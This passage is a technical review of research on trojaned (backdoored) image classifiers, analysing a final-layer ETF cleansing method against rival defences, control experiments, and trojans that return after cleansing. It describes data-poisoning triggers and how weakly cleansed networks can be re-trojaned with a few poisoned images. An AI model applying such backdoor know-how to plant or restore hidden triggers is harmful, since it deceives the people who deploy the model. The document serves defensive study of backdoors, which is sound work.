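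On CIFAR-100, it is less clear whether class imbalance explains the unequal lengths, which are measured as the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. For the weights, the calculation from class sizes alone gives 0.019 at a poison rate of 1% and 0.057 at 5%. Gu and colleagues measured 0.017 and 0.053, against 0.009 without a trojan, so imbalance could account for nearly all of the change. But a target-class weight vector about half as long as the others would also give a value near 0.05, because the measure doesn't distinguish a vector that is too long from one that is too short. Measuring that vector's length on CIFAR-100 would settle the question.

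On GTSRB, the fourth-root rule gives about 0.20 for the untrojaned network, and Gu and colleagues measured 0.18. At a poison rate of 20%, the rule gives 0.24 to 0.25, depending on the target class, but they measured 0.28, so imbalance seems to explain only part of the rise here. All these comparisons are rough because the model penalises long features directly, whereas training usually penalises the weights in every layer.

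Class imbalance can also change the angles between weight vectors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a finding by Fang and colleagues that the weight vectors of the small classes collapse together under imbalance. After poisoning on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, every class except the target is a small class. The effect is slight with weak penalties. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the cosine between two non-target weight vectors moves from −0.111 to −0.105. Stronger penalties increase the effect because they first shrink the directions that separate small classes.

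So imbalance can raise NC1 after all. If the means of two rare road sign classes move closer together, S_B shrinks in the direction that separates them. Because NC1 divides by S_B, halving the distance between the means quadruples that direction's contribution to NC1, even if no class has become more spread out. Rare classes also contribute little to the total loss, so they may take longer to collapse. Either effect could contribute to the steep rise in NC1 on GTSRB, where poisoning makes an already imbalanced dataset much more imbalanced.

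### The missing control experiments

Gu and colleagues compare trojaned networks with networks trained on the original data. The two differ in class sizes, false labels and the trigger all at once. The main text of their paper describes no untrojaned network with the class sizes of the poisoned data, and none with the same number of random labelling errors. (They do test imbalanced data, but only as the clean images for cleansing.)

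The first control needs 9,500 genuine images of one class, and CIFAR-10 doesn't contain that many of any class. Repeating images would not help much, since identical images have identical features and would make the class look more collapsed. Shrinking all the training sets in proportion is simpler. For a poison rate of 10%, four networks would be enough, each trained on about 26,300 images.

| Network | Target class | Each other class |
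|---|---|---|
| Equal classes | 2,631 genuine | 2,631 |
| Unequal classes | 5,000 genuine | 2,368 |
| Random mislabelling | 2,632 genuine and 2,368 from other classes | 2,368 |
| Trojan | 2,632 genuine and 2,368 from other classes, with the trigger | 2,368 |

Each row changes one thing from the row above: first the class sizes, then the labels, then the trigger. If the unequal classes alone raised NC1 as much as the trojan did, the rise would not be evidence of a trojan. Under the symmetry hypothesis of Gu and colleagues, the trojaned network must be less collapsed than the untrojaned one with unequal classes. The memorization account suggests that it should be more collapsed than the randomly mislabelled one, at least on clean test images.

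Networks take longer to fit random errors than a trigger, so it would be best to compare them both at the same total number of epochs and at the same number of epochs after zero training error. Each network would also need several training runs, because small differences in NC1 could come from the random starting weights. On CIFAR-100, for example, Gu and colleagues measured an NC1 of 0.892 without a trojan, 0.917 at a poison rate of 1% and 0.883 at 5%.

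GTSRB matters most because it is the dataset on which NC1 clearly rose. With the largest class as the target and a poison rate of 5%, the same shrinking would leave about 110 images in the smallest class, which is probably enough. At 20% it would leave about 40, so it would be easier to remove images only from the target class of the poisoned data until it is back to its original size, keeping its share of triggered images the same. If NC1 stayed high, the enlarged target class could not be the cause.

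## Cleansing by replacing the final layer

ETF-FT, the cleansing method of Gu and colleagues, replaces a network's final-layer weights with a random simplex ETF and retrains the earlier layers on clean data. A defender needs the network's weights, the means to train it and a small set of clean, labelled images. For CIFAR-10, 5% of the training set is 2,500 images and 1% is 500. The clean images don't have to come from the original training set, and the defender doesn't have to know the target class or what the trigger looks like.

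ETF-FT doesn't involve calculating NC1 or any other measure of collapse, and its steps are the same whether or not the network contains a trojan.

### Building a random simplex ETF

For K classes and m features, the final layer's weight matrix W has K rows, one weight vector per class, and m columns. The construction starts from K random directions in the feature space, all of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another. They form the columns of an m-by-K matrix U. A common way to get them is to fill a matrix with random numbers and apply a QR decomposition, which makes the columns perpendicular. Then

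W = √(K/(K−1)) · (I − 11ᵀ/K) Uᵀ

where I is the K-by-K identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a K-by-K matrix of ones. Multiplying by I − 11ᵀ/K subtracts the average of the K directions from each of them. This pushes the directions apart, so that the cosine between any two falls from zero to −1/(K−1). It also shortens them, and the square root brings their length back to 1. (In the November 2024 version of their paper, Gu and colleagues write the classes as columns, so the result needs transposing before it fits the final layer.)

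To check this for any K, multiply W by its own transpose. UᵀU is the identity matrix, and subtracting the average twice is the same as subtracting it once, so

W Wᵀ = (K/(K−1)) (I − 11ᵀ/K)

The diagonal entries, which are the squared lengths, equal 1. The other entries, which are the cosines, equal −1/(K−1).

With three classes of road sign and four features, U could have the columns (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, ½, −½, −½). Their average is (½, ⅙, ⅙, −⅙). Subtracting this average from each column and multiplying the results by √(3/2), about 1.225, gives the new final layer.

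| Class | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.816 |
| Speed limit | 0 | −0.816 | 0.408 | −0.408 |
| Warning | 0 | 0.408 | −0.816 | −0.408 |

The squared length of the "stop" vector is 0.167 + 0.167 + 0.667 = 1. Its dot product with the "speed limit" vector is −0.333 + 0.167 − 0.333 = −0.5, which is the cosine of 120 degrees. The other lengths and cosines are the same.

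This construction uses K perpendicular directions, so it needs at least K features. That is one more than necessary, because a simplex ETF fits into K − 1 dimensions, as three vectors at 120 degrees fit into a plane. The extra dimension rarely matters for the networks that Gu and colleagues cleansed, a ResNet-18 with 512 features and a vision transformer with 768. Both have more than enough features for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but neither has enough for a simplex ETF with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

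### What fine-tuning has to repair

The defender replaces the old W with the new one, freezes it, and fine-tunes the rest of the network on the clean images. The published algorithm replaces and freezes only the weight matrix, so the constants b_k presumably start at their values from the attacker's training and can change during fine-tuning.

Right after the replacement, the network is nearly useless because the random directions in W are unrelated to the old features. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically around 0.04 in magnitude. But the trojan is still there. Suppose that genuine speed-limit signs and stop signs with stickers both have the features (2, 0, 0, 3) in the four-feature example. The new layer gives them a score of 2.45 for "stop" and −1.22 for each of the other classes, so the network classifies them all as stop signs. The sticker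 still gives a stop sign the same features as a speed-limit sign, and only the label assigned to those features has changed.

Fine-tuning then teaches the network to label the genuine speed-limit signs correctly again. For an image with label k, reducing the cross-entropy loss pushes the features in the direction

w_k − (p_1 w_1 + … + p_K w_K)

where p_j is the probability that the network currently gives to class j. The weight vectors can't move, so the earlier layers have to change until the features fit them.

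None of the clean images carries the trigger, so the loss does not directly penalise the network for responding to it. The earlier layers could learn to rotate the old features to match the new weights. The features of stop signs with stickers would then rotate with those of speed-limit signs, and the trojan would still work. The cleansing succeeds only if the network changes how it recognises speed-limit signs, or at least loses its response to the sticker during training.

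### Symmetry or relearning

Gu and colleagues fix the final layer's weights as a perfectly symmetric ETF to prevent the trojan from deforming that layer and to reset it to a form known to be compatible with good classification. They are motivated mainly by the final-layer weight vectors, whose lengths are more unequal in their trojaned CIFAR-10 networks than in the clean one. NC1 gives the method little support, because the cleansing experiments use CIFAR-10, where NC1 didn't differ significantly between clean and trojaned networks.

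Earlier work on fixed final layers supports the claim about good classification. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021), Zhihui Zhu, Ding and colleagues fixed the final layer as a simplex ETF from the start of training and lost no accuracy on test images. This property isn't unique to an ETF, since Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry had already found in *Fix Your Classifier* (2018) that networks with other fixed final layers learned most tasks with little or no loss of accuracy. Both groups trained their networks from scratch on full training sets. ETF-FT is a harder task because it involves fitting existing features to a new final layer using a few hundred or a few thousand images.

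An ETF final layer is compatible with good classification, which explains why clean accuracy survives but not why the trojan disappears. Correcting a deformation in the weights can't fully explain the removal, because ETF-FT also removes a trojan that an attacker has trained into a network whose final layer was an exact ETF throughout training. That layer had no deformation to correct, so something else must have broken the link from trigger to target class.

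A rival explanation is that any new, frozen final layer would work, because it forces the network to relearn its features from clean data. This data doesn't reinforce the old response to the trigger, so that response fades as the earlier layers change. Gu and colleagues describe a related tradeoff, in which disturbing a trojaned network more makes the trigger less effective but also makes clean accuracy harder to recover.

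The two explanations have different implications for which ETF to use. A defender could rotate the ETF so that its vectors lie as close as possible to the old class means. The rotated ETF would be just as symmetric as a random one, but the features would have to move much less. If symmetry removes the trojan, the rotated ETF should cleanse about as well as a random one and keep more clean accuracy. If relearning removes the trojan, more of it should survive. Gu and colleagues leave the choice of ETF to future work.

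### Experiments with other final layers

*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of retraining a trojaned network on clean data. One of them, FE-tuning, gives the network a new random final layer, freezes it and retrains everything else. This is the same as ETF-FT, except that the frozen layer is random instead of an ETF. FT-init also starts the final layer from random weights but keeps it trainable. Linear probing retrains only the final layer.

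The table gives averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, covering four attacks at poison rates of 1% and 0.5% of the training set. The attacks are the BadNets patch, a faint cartoon picture blended over the whole image, a barely visible pattern that differs from image to image, and the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues.

| Method | Final layer | Earlier layers | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
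|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleansing | Old | Old | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Linear probing | Old weights, trainable | Frozen | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Old weights, trainable | Trainable | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| FT-init | Random start, trainable | Trainable | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| FE-tuning | Random, frozen | Trainable | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Feature shift tuning | Random start, trainable, kept away from old weights | Trainable | 93.3% | 0.4% |

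FT-init and FE-tuning differ only in whether the final layer can change during fine-tuning. When it can, it adapts to the old features, so the features need to change less. Freezing it cut the average attack success rate from 52.6% to 15.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Min and colleagues also tried freezing the original final layer, instead of a random one, while retraining the features, but the features didn't change enough. These results fit the relearning explanation well, since nobody designed the random layer to be symmetric.

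After FE-tuning, the label-consistent attack still had a success rate of 65% at a poison rate of 1%. In another experiment, on Tiny-ImageNet with a pretrained transformer, FE-tuning removed the trojans almost completely but cut average clean accuracy from 85.2% to 71.5%. A pretrained network already has useful features, and FE-tuning can lose them because the random frozen layer is set without regard to how they are arranged.

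Feature shift tuning, the method that Min and colleagues recommend, tries to move the features without this loss. The final layer starts from random weights and stays trainable, and training minimises

loss on clean images + α ⟨w, w_old⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

The term ⟨w, w_old⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding new and old weights. It is large when the new layer points the same way as the old one, so the penalty steers the new layer away from the attacker's. The penalty's strength, α, was 0.2 for CIFAR-10. Without the condition on length, training could make the penalty arbitrarily negative by lengthening the new weight vector. Because the layer also learns from the clean images, its directions can suit the features better than random ones.

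On Tiny-ImageNet, this method kept clean accuracy at 79.7%, with an average attack success rate of 0.2%. On CIFAR-10, it took 10 epochs instead of the 100 that Min and colleagues used for FE-tuning, and it held the overall attack success rate below 2% with only 50 clean images. Removing these trojans doesn't require an ETF, since the trained final layer doesn't have to be one.

A further test suggests that the attacker's link can survive in the layers just below the last one. Min and colleagues used a version of VGG-19 that ends in more than one linear layer. Feature shift tuning failed when they applied it to only the last of these layers, but worked when they applied it to all of them. ETF-FT also replaces only the last layer, so it may not work unchanged on such a network.

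### How the poison rate affects the comparison

At high poison rates, the final layer seems to matter more. With 10% of the training set poisoned, linear probing alone brought the success rate of all four attacks below 5%, although it changed none of the features. To find out why, Min and colleagues plotted the features of a network trojaned with the blended picture. At a poison rate of 10%, the triggered images formed a separate cluster from the genuine images of the target class, whereas at 1% the two groups were mixed together.

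If the triggered images form a separate cluster, the final layer has to assign that cluster to the target class, and retraining the layer on clean images can undo the assignment. But if they overlap with the genuine images, any final layer that recognises the genuine images will also accept many of the triggered ones. This gives some support to Gu and colleagues' first reason, because at high poison rates the trojan depends on the state of the final layer. It doesn't show that the final layer has to be symmetric, since linear probing doesn't impose an ETF either.

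It also makes their experiments less informative about why ETF-FT works. Their cleansing tests use networks trained with a poison rate of 10%, or about 9% of the whole training set. At about that rate, even a repair confined to the final layer can work. Tests at lower rates, where a repair has to change the features, would better distinguish between the explanations.

### Testing whether the symmetry matters

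An ablation could test whether the ETF itself matters by running ETF-FT with a frozen random final layer that isn't an ETF. Everything else would stay the same, including the trojaned network, the clean images and the length of training. The average length of the weight vectors should also match, because longer vectors produce larger scores from the same features. Gu and colleagues don't report this test in the March 2025 version of their paper, but they compare ETF-FT with ordinary fine-tuning and five other cleansing methods.

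FE-tuning uses a random final layer, but Min and colleagues didn't compare this layer with an ETF. Comparing their figures directly with those of Gu and colleagues would be unreliable, because the two groups used different poison rates and amounts of clean data.

The ablation itself also has a problem, because a random final layer is already very close to a simplex ETF. Ten weight vectors, each with 512 random numbers from a normal distribution, are nearly perpendicular, and their lengths typically vary by about 3%. They differ from an ETF mainly because their average has not been subtracted. Subtracting it does not affect fine-tuning with a frozen layer, because it changes the scores of all classes by the same amount, and the class probabilities depend only on differences between scores.

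These random vectors vary even less in length than the weight vectors in Gu and colleagues' untrojaned GTSRB network, whose lengths vary by about 18%. FE-tuning on a ResNet-18 is therefore almost the same method as ETF-FT, apart from the scale of the weights and the details of training. If the two methods gave equal results, the exact ETF would be unnecessary, but approximate symmetry could still be what removes the trojan.

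A sharper test would freeze a clearly asymmetric final layer, such as one where one weight vector is half as long as the others or where several classes have vectors at small angles to one another. If this layer removed the trojan as well as an ETF did, the relearning explanation would be much stronger. Clean accuracy might suffer, since classes with similar weight vectors are harder to separate, so the comparison would have to consider both clean accuracy and trojan removal. Including an ETF rotated towards the old class means would test the effect of symmetry with little relearning.

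GTSRB would be a good place to run these tests, because FE-tuning, which freezes a random final layer, had very uneven results there. It reduced the attack success rate to between 0.02% and 7.4% against the BadNets patch, but left it at 82% to 96% against the blended picture, where feature shift tuning reduced it to 3.2% or less. Random layers are already nearly symmetric, so an exact ETF would probably do poorly against the blended picture too. If it did well, that would be the best evidence so far that its exact symmetry matters.

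## How well the cleansing works

Gu and colleagues ran all their cleansing experiments on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 10%. They trojaned two networks, PreAct-ResNet18 and ViT-B/16, a transformer that splits each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They used two attacks, the BadNets patch and TrojanNN. In TrojanNN, the attacker picks vulnerable neurons in a trained network, designs a trigger that excites them, and then strengthens the effect with poisoned data.

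The experiments compared ETF-FT with ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean images and with five published methods from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger and prunes the neurons that seem to respond to it. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network, then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention patterns. NPD inserts an extra layer and trains it to block triggers. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network with a modified optimiser that shrinks the weights of neurons linked to the trojan. I-BAU alternates between searching for a trigger-like change to the images and training the network to resist it.

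### Two attacks on two networks

Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, as percentages. The best rival is whichever of the five published methods had the lowest attack success rate, excluding any that lost more than ten points of clean accuracy. The ResNet figures are averages over ten trials, and the ViT figures come from a single trial.

| Attack, network, clean data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best rival | ETF-FT |
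|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, ResNet, 5% | 88.95 / 95.06 | 91.63 / 10.03 | Neural Cleanse: 91.57 / 0.98 | 91.77 / 2.85 |
| BadNets, ResNet, 1% | 88.95 / 95.06 | 90.20 / 22.04 | Neural Cleanse: 89.90 / 1.12 | 90.24 / 4.22 |
| BadNets, ViT, 5% | 95.43 / 87.06 | 96.06 / 20.46 | Neural Cleanse: 96.08 / 0.28 | 91.99 / 1.15 |
| BadNets, ViT, 1% | 95.43 / 87.06 | 95.74 / 36.87 | Neural Cleanse: 95.61 / 2.70 | 87.55 / 1.60 |
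| TrojanNN, ResNet, 5% | 91.17 / 99.90 | 91.92 / 3.12 | NAD: 91.36 / 1.51 | 92.39 / 0.04 |
| TrojanNN, ResNet, 1% | 91.17 / 99.90 | 90.60 / 3.75 | NAD: 88.39 / 2.99 | 91.01 / 0.00 |
| TrojanNN, ViT, 5% | 96.67 / 100.00 | 95.94 / 100.00 | Neural Cleanse: 96.80 / 2.33 | 95.34 / 10.76 |
| TrojanNN, ViT, 1% | 96.67 / 100.00 | 95.98 / 100.00 | Neural Cleanse: 96.52 / 40.96 | 95.04 / 10.11 |

ETF-FT did best against TrojanNN on the ResNet, where it cut the attack success rate from 99.90% to 0.04% and slightly raised clean accuracy. However, ordinary fine-tuning alone cut the rate to about 3%, so this trojan wasn't hard to weaken. Ordinary fine-tuning with 5% clean data also improved clean accuracy on both trojaned ResNets, by 2.7 points in the BadNets case, so the original training had evidently left room for improvement.

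In half of the rows, the best competing method had a lower attack success rate than ETF-FT, but it wasn't always the same method. Neural Cleanse, which did well against BadNets, left an average attack success rate of 41% against TrojanNN on the ResNet with 5% clean data. The standard deviation was 48 points, about what ten trials would give if the cleansing failed completely in four and succeeded in six. With 1% clean data, the average was 71%.

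ETF-FT was more dependable than ordinary fine-tuning and the five published methods. Its highest average attack success rate across the four ResNet settings was 4.2%, while each of the others exceeded 10% in at least one setting. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect might reasonably prefer it to a method that sometimes does better and sometimes fails.

The case for ETF-FT is weaker on the ViT. With 1% clean data, it reduced the success rate of the BadNets trigger to 1.60%, the lowest of any method, but clean accuracy fell from 95.43% to 87.55%. Neural Cleanse reduced the attack's success rate to 2.70% with no loss of clean accuracy, and most users would probably prefer that result. A pretrained transformer also lost much of its accuracy under FE-tuning, the similar method with a random frozen layer. Gu and colleagues believe that a better choice of ETF could reduce ETF-FT's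 loss of accuracy.

Against TrojanNN, the same procedure on the same kind of network with the same amount of clean data lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Each result comes from a single trial, so it's impossible to tell whether the difference came from the attack, the random ETF or the training settings.

### The 10% that remains, and the images that go elsewhere

About 10% of triggered images still went to the target class after ETF-FT on the ViT with TrojanNN. This remainder seems to be real. An untrojaned network would score the same if the calculation wrongly included images of the target class, but Neural Cleanse's score of 2.33% in the same setting, with a clean accuracy of 96.80%, would then be very unlikely.

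An attack success rate of about 10% after cleansing could have two causes. The trojan may still work on one triggered image in ten, or the trigger may disrupt the cleansed network so badly that its predictions are random, which with ten classes would also send about 10% of the images to the target class. The attack success rate can't distinguish between these cases because it counts only the images that reach the target class.

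An untrojaned network with a clean accuracy of 92% spreads its 8% of errors over nine wrong classes, so on average it would assign about 0.9% of the images from other classes to any given target. Neural Cleanse's 0.98% against BadNets is close to that rate, but ETF-FT's 0.00% against TrojanNN is below it. The network may rarely confuse other classes with this target, or the trigger may still influence the network and now push images towards some other class.

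Researchers can check for this by measuring trigger accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class. Yang, Xu and colleagues report it for their cleansing method in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026). In one test, they cleansed a vision transformer of a trojan whose trigger is a picture blended over the whole image. Afterwards, the attack success rate was 0.91% and clean accuracy was 94.00%, but trigger accuracy was only 67.58%. The overlaid picture makes the images harder to recognise, which may explain some of the errors. With the BadNets patch, which covers little of the image, trigger accuracy was 94.00%. Gu and colleagues don't report trigger accuracy for ETF-FT.

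### Filters and imperfect clean data

A patch is an easy trigger to imagine and search for. Gu and colleagues also tried two Instagram-style filters that change the whole picture: Gotham, which blurs it and turns it grey, and Lomo, which darkens the edges. In two further tests with the BadNets patch, they made the clean images less suitable, either by erasing random blocks of each image or by making the class sizes unequal. All the tests used the ResNet, with 5% clean data for the filter tests and 1% for the other two. The table has the same format as before, with standard deviations for the attack success rate.

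| Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best rival | ETF-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gotham filter | 93.66 / 100 | 89.84 / 24.5 ± 21.6 | NPD: 87.21 / 3.9 ± 5.3 | 85.40 / 14.9 ± 20.7 |
| Lomo filter | 93.21 / 100 | 89.92 / 3.6 ± 2.1 | FT-SAM: 86.93 / 1.8 ± 1.0 | 85.33 / 2.3 ± 1.3 |
| Erased blocks | 88.95 / 95.06 | 81.66 / 1.8 ± 0.5 | FT-SAM: 85.23 / 1.2 ± 0.5 | 87.99 / 3.4 ± 2.8 |
| Unequal classes | 88.95 / 95.06 | 86.01 / 23.0 ± 19.8 | Neural Cleanse: 88.43 / 1.2 ± 0.3 | 88.16 / 7.2 ± 2.1 |

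Gu and colleagues conclude that ETF-FT remains effective against filters, which is fair for Lomo but too generous for Gotham. The standard deviation of Gotham's attack success rate is larger than the average, and because the rate can't be negative, some runs must have gone much worse than others. For example, nine runs at 8% and one at 77% would give roughly these figures. A defender cleanses a model once and usually lacks the trigger needed to check the result, so an occasional bad run is a serious problem. With both filters, ETF-FT also lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, and FT-SAM did better on both accuracy and trojan removal.

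When blocks of the fine-tuning images were erased, ETF-FT kept more clean accuracy than any other method. Fine-tuning on these damaged images lowered clean accuracy by about seven points for FT and Neural Cleanse, and by more than twenty for NAD. Freezing the final layer may have helped ETF-FT, since the symmetric layer then can't adapt to the peculiarities of 500 damaged images.

Removing the trojan in this test is easier than it looks. Ordinary fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 22% with 500 intact images but only 1.8% with 500 damaged ones. An erased block looks rather like a patch, and the damaged images have correct labels, so fine-tuning on them probably teaches the network to ignore patches. A filter trigger combined with erased blocks would be a fairer test.

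With unequal classes, Neural Cleanse was better than ETF-FT on both measures. (NPD has identical figures, down to the standard deviations, in the tests with erased blocks and unequal classes, so one set is probably a copying error.)

### Cleansing after 120 epochs

Gu and colleagues also cleansed a ResNet that had trained for only 120 epochs instead of 350, just long enough to reach zero training error. Cleansing reduced the BadNets trigger's success rate from 94.78% to 0.86% with 5% clean data and to 0.72% with 1%, compared with 2.85% and 4.22% for the network trained for 350 epochs. Clean accuracy was lower by 0.5 and 0.7 points.

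ETF-FT therefore doesn't require the attacker's network to have gone through late-stage collapse, so a defender can use it without knowing how long the model was trained.

The result also weakens the reading of the theory in which the trojan works mainly by disturbing an arrangement that forms after zero training error. On that reading, restoring the arrangement should help less before it has formed, but cleansing worked at least as well. The relearning explanation fits better, because features that have had less time to settle should be easier to change. Symmetry could still play a part, because ETF-FT imposes the symmetric layer itself, however long the original training lasted.

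The difference between 120 and 350 epochs may not be reliable. Only the cleansed results have standard deviations, so the ten trials seem to repeat the cleansing of a single trojaned network. If so, the deviations measure variation between cleansing runs, but not between trojaned networks. Repeating the attack with several random starts at both training lengths would show whether longer training makes the trojan harder to remove.

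### The same rival in different hands

For the ResNet, Gu and colleagues used the published settings of the rival methods. For the ViT, they lightly tuned every method, including their own, by varying the batch size, learning rate, training schedule, and decay. Several of the rival methods were not designed for transformers. I-BAU reduced the clean accuracy of the BadNets ViT to 25.96% with 5% clean data and to 12.91% with 1%, which is barely better than guessing. These results suggest an unsuitable setup more than a limit of the method.

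Gu and colleagues acknowledge that careful adaptation might help the competing methods. They argue that someone who outsources training is unlikely to be an expert, so a method that works without adaptation is more useful. This is a good argument about convenience, but a competent defender can't tell from it which method removes trojans best.

Even on residual networks, results for the same rival method can differ greatly between studies. With 1% clean data, Gu and colleagues found that I-BAU left TrojanNN an attack success rate of 99.91%. Yang and colleagues tested I-BAU against the same attack on CIFAR-10, also with 1% clean data, and measured 1.31%. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-Guard*, used 10% clean data and measured 4.08%. The studies differ in their networks, attack details and amounts of data, but a gap between 1% and nearly 100% is too large to rank I-BAU from a single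 study.

Results on CIFAR-10 may also make a method look more effective than it is. Xiao and colleagues tested FT-SAM against the same nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. After FT-SAM, the average attack success rate was 5.0% on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. For SIG, an attack that leaves the labels correct, the rate was 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and 89.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 results would not have led a reader to expect this, and ETF-FT has results only on that dataset.

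Gu and colleagues measured collapse at poison rates from 1% to 20% but tested the cleansing at only one rate. This is another gap, since some repairs that work at about 10% fail at lower rates.

### What a fuller test would include

Testing on a narrow choice of data is common in the field. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the 183 papers in their review tested defences on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used the full ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. Most relied on visible patches, and almost none considered an attacker who knows the defence. The papers almost never reported how much time, memory or computation was needed.

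Abad and colleagues ran over 3,000 experiments with about 15 defences, five attacks, four network designs and three datasets of increasing difficulty. Defences that worked well on easy data often did substantially worse on harder data or against less visible triggers.

Gu and colleagues met these standards better than most in some respects. They included a transformer and an attacker who trains with a fixed ETF, and they repeated the ResNet experiments. A fuller test of ETF-FT would add a dataset with many classes, clean-label attacks, less visible triggers and several poison rates. It would also include measurements of the time and memory the method uses.

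A fuller evaluation would also include networks without a trojan. Abad and colleagues say that papers too rarely report behaviour under benign conditions, and this matters particularly for ETF-FT, which a defender would apply to any suspect model. If cleansing also lowered an untrojaned ViT's accuracy by eight points, users would usually lose that accuracy for no benefit, since most suspect models are presumably harmless.

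Abad and colleagues warn of bias in how researchers choose training settings. A researcher who has the trigger can try several learning rates and keep the one with the lowest attack success rate, but a real defender can measure only clean accuracy. On the ViT, ordinary fine-tuning kept clean accuracy at 96% while TrojanNN still worked on every triggered image, so a defender checking clean accuracy would not have noticed that the trojan remained. A fair comparison would fix the settings in advance or choose them using clean images alone.

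### Trojans that come back

A method can also pass all these tests yet leave the trojan easy to restore. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this on networks cleansed by five existing methods, including FT-SAM, I-BAU and their own feature shift tuning. They briefly retrained each network on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. A network that had really lost the trojan should learn it from so few examples about as slowly as a network that never had one.

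All five methods failed this test. After five epochs of retraining, the attack success rate again averaged about 85% for feature shift tuning and 82% for ANP, a pruning method. The same retraining left the rate low in untrojaned networks and in networks that the researchers had cleansed using the real trigger with correct labels, which they call exact purification. A defender can't normally do this, but it shows that lasting removal is possible.

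In a further experiment, Min and colleagues made small changes to the triggered images instead of the cleansed networks' weights. On CIFAR-10, this raised the attack success rate by 66 percentage points on average. The cleansed networks evidently still contained part of the trojan, which ordinary tests hadn't detected.

To find out why exact purification lasted, they blended the weights of the trojaned network with those of each cleansed one:

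W_t = (1 − t) W_trojaned + t W_cleansed

At t = 1 the blend is the cleansed network, and lowering t moves it back towards the trojaned one. For the ordinary methods, the attack success rate passed 20% once the trojaned network's share of the blend exceeded about half. For exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% over the same range and rose only when the trojaned share exceeded 80%. Min and colleagues concluded that the ordinary methods stop too close to the trojaned network, at the first point where the trigger no longer works.

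The proposed remedy, path-aware minimisation, trains the network to classify correctly even when its weights are moved part of the way back towards those of the trojaned network. At every step, it shifts a copy of the weights in that direction, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the actual weights. The training images include some with a reconstructed trigger and correct labels. On a ResNet-18 with a poison rate of 10%, the average attack success rate was 1.4% after cleansing and 3.7% after the retraining test. On Tiny-ImageNet, the rate rose from 1.6% to 7.5%, so the protection was good but incomplete.

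ETF-FT wasn't among the five methods, and Gu and colleagues report no test of this kind. Feature shift tuning also starts from a new final layer and keeps it away from the old one, and it failed, so it is doubtful that replacing the whole final layer takes the network far enough from the trojaned one. If the earlier layers still respond to the trigger, a few poisoned images may be enough to connect this response to the target class again. A user who cleanses a model and later fine-tunes it on data from the internet would face that risk.

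### Newer methods for image classifiers

Several groups published cleansing methods in 2026 without comparing them with ETF-FT. The table lists their CIFAR-10 results alongside those of ETF-FT. All three studies used a poison rate of 10%, and each arrow points from the value before cleansing to the value after.

| Method | Clean data | BadNets: clean accuracy | BadNets: attack success | TrojanNN: clean accuracy | TrojanNN: attack success |
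|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETF-FT | 5% | 88.95 → 91.77 | 95.06 → 2.85 | 91.17 → 92.39 | 99.90 → 0.04 |
| ETF-FT | 1% | 88.95 → 90.24 | 95.06 → 4.22 | 91.17 → 91.01 | 99.90 → 0.00 |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion | 1% | 96.36 → 95.85 | 96.00 → 0.44 | 96.67 → 94.45 | 100.00 → 0.93 |
| CL-Guard | 10% | 91.66 → 91.70 | 93.53 → 0.32 | 93.40 → 92.67 | 99.99 → 3.76 |

The newer methods have lower attack success rates against BadNets, and ETF-FT has the lowest against TrojanNN. These results don't properly rank the methods, because the test conditions differed. CL-Guard had two to ten times as many clean images as ETF-FT. Yang and colleagues added trojans to clean networks that were already accurate, which may make the trojans easier to remove than ones present from the start. They also describe their clean images as 1% of the training set in one place and as a sample from 1% of the test set in another,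 so they could have used 500 images or 100.

Logit-Margin Repulsion begins by finding the target class. The defender trains the network on clean images to get its answers wrong until it is close to guessing, then checks which class it favours. Yang and colleagues report that this identified the target class in every test. The next step pushes the score of that class down on clean images from all other classes, using the penalty

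max(0, z_c − max_{j≠c} z_j + 3)

where z_c is the score of the suspected target class c and the inner maximum is the highest score of any other class. The penalty disappears only when the target class trails by at least 3. The method then prunes the features whose link to the target class changed most and fine-tunes the network to recover accuracy on that class.

A short calculation explains why a gap on clean images can protect against a trigger that the defender has never seen. Suppose that the trigger shifts an image's features by v, and that class b has the highest score of the other classes before the trigger appears. The target class then gains on class b by

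(w_c − w_b) · v ≤ ‖w_c − w_b‖ ‖v‖

If the gap is larger than the right-hand side, the trigger can't make the target class win. A defender doesn't know v, so Yang and colleagues chose the value 3 based on what worked in their experiments.

The same inequality shows what ETF-FT's geometry can and can't do. With ten classes and an ETF of unit vectors, ‖w_c − w_b‖ is about 1.49 for every pair, so no class's weight vector makes it easier to reach than another. But the ETF doesn't limit v, so a trigger that still moves the features a long way towards w_c will still work. Only retraining the earlier layers can prevent that. Logit-Margin Repulsion deliberately treats one class differently from the others, and its low attack success rates are a further sign that removing a trojan doesn't require symmetry.

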